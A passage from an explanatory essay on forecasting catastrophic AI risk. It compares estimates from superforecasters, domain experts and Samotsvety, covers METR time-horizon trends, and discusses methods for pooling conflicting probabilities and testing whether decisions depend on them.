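LEAP has also produced a forecast that can almost be checked. METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The panel forecast the longest horizon that any model would reach at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours at the time, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours and the median expert 3.4. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's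 Mythos model.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is for 50% reliability, so it cannot be compared directly with the panel's forecast. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar. If the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it would have passed ten hours by late November, about three times the superforecasters' figure.

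This is a rough extrapolation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that errors in the estimates of how long humans take could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Even ten hours divided by 2.3 is more than four, so the panel's forecast still looks too low.

The experts gave almost the same number as the superforecasters. Specialists have also found the measure hard to forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has long worked on AI timelines, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after one model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's later figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although the change of tasks makes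 the match hard to interpret.

The panel's views on danger are harder to compare with the 2022 figures because they cover events that can be much smaller than the XPT's AI catastrophe, such as an infrastructure failure or a cyberattack. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave 62%.

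LEAP also asked about AI catastrophes on the XPT's scale, but FRI's summary gives only the experts' medians, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have moved from the XPT's 2.13%. The experts' median estimate of the chance by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

The experts' figures suggest that people can expect faster progress without expecting more catastrophe. In *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. If the risk under progress between those two speeds is 2% to 10%, the overall estimate is 4% to 8%. That is below the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT, but the two panels may differ because the XPT's experts had unusually strong ties to EA.

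### Samotsvety's forecasts after 2022

Samotsvety revised its AGI timelines in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Eight forecasters gave average probabilities of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, and their median years averaged 2041. The group now gave about 50% by 2041, substantially higher than its 32% by 2042 four months before, though Samotsvety (2023) called the earlier numbers "a bit lower".

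The definition of AGI had also changed to a system that could pass a Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose the machine and compare it with highly knowledgeable people who can consult experts. The forecasters also attributed the increase to having spent more time using the latest systems, and to some of them moving from estimates based on general statistical rules towards thinking through AI progress year by year. The group warned that its track record came mostly from questions that resolve within twelve months.

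The two groups' forecasts for 2030 can be tested later. The XPT superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. Samotsvety gave a 31% chance that AGI, as defined by its Turing test, would arrive by 2030. If both definitions are treated as the same event, which is a simplification, the arrival of AGI by 2030 would favour Samotsvety over the superforecasters by 31 to 1. If AGI does not arrive by then, the result would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.4 to 1, because they gave that outcome 99% and Samotsvety gave it 69%.

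In October 2024, Samotsvety gave a 10% chance that AI would directly cause more than a million deaths in a single year within the next ten years. The six individual forecasts were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The forecaster who said 40% thought superintelligence had a 40% chance of arriving in that time, and put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it did and 20% if it did not. The deaths could come from a war fought with AI weapons, though another forecaster was unsure whether such wars should count.

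A million deaths is about 1/800 of the death toll of an AI catastrophe as the XPT defined it. The 10% figure therefore doesn't conflict with the superforecasters' very low estimates of catastrophe by 2030 and 2050, and it doesn't show whether Samotsvety still puts the chance of takeover at 25%. The group's website listed no newer forecasts as of February 2026, so the September 2022 figure is its latest published estimate of that risk.

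## How to use two estimates that conflict

Neither group's track record is enough to show which estimate of catastrophe is closer to the truth. People who need a number have therefore chosen between the groups for other reasons, and some argue against using either estimate.

### Positions on whom to trust

In Samotsvety's 2022 post, Lifland ranked sources of AI risk forecasts by how much he preferred them. He put first people with good general judgement who have spent a lot of time forecasting AI risk, such as Cotra and Carlsmith, then Samotsvety's aggregate, then an aggregate of superforecasters. He was least sure where to put AI experts who have good judgement but little practice at such forecasts, and thought they could belong anywhere from second to fourth. He gave Metaculus little weight because its incentives encourage shallow forecasts on many questions.

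Lifland admits to bias in ranking Samotsvety above superforecasters. The ranking favours people who have spent a long time on the subject, who were often worried to begin with. But it doesn't simply favour the highest number, since Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% by 2070 was well below Samotsvety's 25% by 2100.

In 2023 someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how to weigh Samotsvety against the XPT. The person who replied gave three reasons to favour the XPT: it had more forecasters, it rewarded them, and those with the best reciprocal scores gave the lowest estimates. They also guessed, in Samotsvety's favour, that its members had thought about the question for longer and knew more about the technology. Sample size is the weakest of these reasons. A median of 88 forecasts is steadier than an aggregate of eleven, but adding forecasters doesn't correct an error that most of them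 share.

Karger declines to pick a group. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, he warns that the truth need not lie between the two groups' estimates. Researchers know very little about how well people forecast rare events, so both estimates could be far too high. Both could also be too low, since the experts most worried about these risks may have been too busy working on them to join. Three superforecasters told Karger they were not joining because they thought the experts were wrong.

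In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay on the site AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that forecasters cannot justify their estimates of extinction risk from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts. Extinction from AI has no close precedent and no reliable theory, so estimates of its risk are only guesses. If policymakers must use a guess, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'.

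A good forecasting record may not show whose estimates of small probabilities to trust. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

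This example matters most for disputes about very small probabilities, such as whether the risk of extinction is 0.38% or one in a million. Telling 25% from 2.13% is much easier. Over twenty events, a forecaster who gives each a 25% chance expects five to happen, while one who gives each a 2.13% chance expects fewer than one. But nobody has twenty past events that resemble an AI takeover.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Hickman also values seeing how forecasts change. Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while news reports conflicted. Russia invaded on 24 February.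 But that question resolved within months, so the example doesn't help much in judging forecasts for 2100. Hickman, who has ties to both FRI and Samotsvety, was working for Metaculus at the time.

The two sides disagree less about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on their essay, points out that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, so policies should work well in that case too.

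### Adopting one number or pooling the two

Adopting one group's number gives the other group no weight, which is hard to defend here because the reasons for preferring either group are modest. Pooling uses both estimates, but the result depends heavily on the method and weights. The table pools Samotsvety's 25% with the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%.

| Weight on Samotsvety | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
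|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| 75% | 19.3% | 14.4% |

Lifland used the geometric mean to combine Samotsvety's own forecasts. With equal weights, odds of 0.333 and 0.0218 give combined odds of 0.085, or a probability of 7.8%. With unequal weights, each group's odds are raised to the power of its weight before being multiplied.

A simple average makes sense for someone who thinks one group is right but doesn't know which. If each group is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is half of 25% plus half of 2.13%. The geometric mean better suits someone who thinks both groups are estimating the same thing and erring by similar amounts in opposite directions. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a forum post about uncertainty in AI forecasts, the post's author calls the geometric mean of odds a sound default but sees a reasonable case for the simple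 average.

Neither method is valid unless both estimates are for the same event. Samotsvety's 25% is for takeover and the superforecasters' 2.13% is for mass death, so neither their simple average (13.6%) nor the geometric mean of their odds (7.8%) is the probability of any particular event. Replacing 2.13% with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction shows how much the choice of event can matter. The simple average falls only to 12.7%, but the geometric mean falls by more than half, to 3.4%.

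A better pair is Samotsvety's 38% and the 6% from Good Judgment's superforecasters, both for existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. With equal weights, these give 22% by simple average and 16.5% by geometric mean of odds. A reader then has to multiply either result by their own probability of AGI by 2070. Someone who puts that at 60% would get 13% or 10%, before adding any risk from AGI that arrives later.

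Pooling also helps less when forecasters share sources of error. If two estimates are equally reliable and their errors are independent, averaging them halves the variance of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the variance by only a quarter. Samotsvety and the superforecasters share some members, and forecasters on both sides read Carlsmith's report or saw its estimate. If that report leaves out something important, both groups may have missed it, and changing the weights on their estimates would not correct the omission.

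### Testing whether the decision changes

Karger advises decision-makers to work through a decision with each group's estimate. If the answer stays the same, they don't need to settle which group is right. If it changes, they should be less confident in their decision.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a precaution would cut its probability by a tenth. If the probability is *p*, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × *p* × 1,000, or 100*p*. That is 25 units at 25%, 2.13 units at 2.13% and 0.38 units at 0.38%. The precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents.

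| Cost of the precaution | Probability at which the choice flips | At 25% | At 2.13% | At 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 units | 0.2% | Take it | Take it | Take it |
| 1 unit | 1% | Take it | Take it | Reject it |
| 5 units | 5% | Take it | Reject it | Reject it |
| 30 units | 30% | Reject it | Reject it | Reject it |

The disagreement doesn't affect whether to take very cheap or very expensive precautions. It matters for those in between, where the decision can also depend on how the two estimates are pooled. For example, a precaution that costs 10% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking at the simple average of 13.6% but not at the geometric mean of 7.8%.

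The table assigns the same loss to all three probabilities, but extinction is worse than a catastrophe that most people survive. Suppose extinction is a loss of 10,000 units and any other catastrophe is still a loss of 1,000. If the superforecasters' 2.13% includes their 0.38% for extinction, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 1.75 units from other catastrophes and 3.8 from extinction, or 5.55 in total. The precaution that costs 5 units is now worth taking even on the superforecasters' estimates.

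A decision can therefore depend as much on how bad extinction would be as on whose forecast to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about taking this reasoning to an extreme. If someone treats extinction as almost infinitely bad, even a tiny probability justifies nearly any precaution, and the test no longer helps.

### A real case: the returns to science

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, ran this kind of test using XPT forecasts about engineered pandemics instead of AI. Faster science makes people healthier and richer, but it could also let terrorists design deadly viruses sooner. Clancy asked whether the benefits outweigh that danger, first with the superforecasters' estimates and then with the domain experts'.

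If we consider only deaths short of extinction, faster science is worth having whichever group's forecasts we use. The benefits outweigh the new dangers as long as those dangers add less than about 0.13% to 0.15% a year to the death rate. The superforecasters' forecasts imply 0.0021% and the experts' 0.0385%, both well below that limit.

The superforecasters' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk of 0.00016%, and the experts' imply 0.02286%, about 140 times as high. With the experts' figure, faster science does more harm than good if humanity's long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. With the superforecasters' figure, that threshold is roughly 20,000 to 100,000 years. Someone who values the future at 5,000 years of present wellbeing would therefore want faster science if the superforecasters are right and oppose it if the experts are.

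Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, partly because people with better reciprocal scores were less worried, and partly because participants who worried about AI also worried more about unrelated dangers. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance to a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%. Clancy thinks this suggests general pessimism among experts, and argues that tournaments would have corrected any general optimism among superforecasters.

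That last step is doubtful for rare events. If something happens about once in fifty years, a forecaster who gives it almost no chance each year will usually outscore one who says 2%, until it happens. Clancy also cites some thin evidence that experts have overestimated dangers, including the danger of biological attacks. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two XPT groups about equally accurate.

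The less trusted group's estimate still matters. Weighting the superforecasters' annual extinction risk at three quarters and the experts' at one quarter gives about 0.0058%, which is 36 times the superforecasters' figure. Clancy doesn't rely on such a calculation, partly out of distrust of models applied so far beyond experience. Clancy also thinks that the dangerous discoveries may already have been made, and that faster science might help end the danger sooner. After allowing for both, Clancy puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6%, and recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

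### Where the superforecasters would spend more

In one part of the XPT, the disagreement about AI also mattered less than the estimates suggest. Before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share each time.

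A third question asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending money on catastrophic risks. AI again came first, except among superforecasters after the tournament, who put nuclear weapons first. Hadshar suggests that participants saw AI as underfunded compared with other risks. That would explain why superforecasters put AI first for extra money but gave nuclear weapons a higher chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 (4%, against 2.13% for AI).

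A philanthropist deciding which existential risk to fund next could therefore make the same choice whichever group they trusted. But participants were dividing money already set aside for existential risks, so their answers don't show whether they would take money from health care or education to reduce those risks, or accept costly limits on AI development. Karger suspects that people who disagree about the size of the risk would still agree on some policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm, but the XPT didn't test this.

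### Common mistakes

Many comparisons treat estimates of takeover, existential catastrophe and extinction as interchangeable. In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, Dickens (2025) notes that the XPT experts gave AI extinction only a 3% chance and says his own estimate is much higher. But the 50% he gives later in the post is for existential catastrophe. The two estimates may still be far apart, but by less than the numbers suggest.

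Another mistake is to count a group's fame as evidence. Karger recalls an XPT expert who based a forecast on the philosopher Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster who objected that this was just one philosopher's opinion. The same objection applies to anyone who cites superforecasters or Samotsvety without considering their reasons or their record on similar questions. A group's fame comes largely from its record, so counting both means counting much of the same evidence twice.

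Readers may also be inclined to trust whichever group agrees with them. Rodriguez told Karger that she would have favoured the superforecasters before the tournament, but wanted to give the experts more weight after seeing that the superforecasters' estimates were lower than her own. She was suspicious of that reaction. People can also misjudge how widely others share their view. Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's forecasts of the long-range risk. A useful check is to imagine the numbers reversed, with Samotsvety at 2% and the superforecasters at 25%, and ask whether the same group would still seem more trustworthy.
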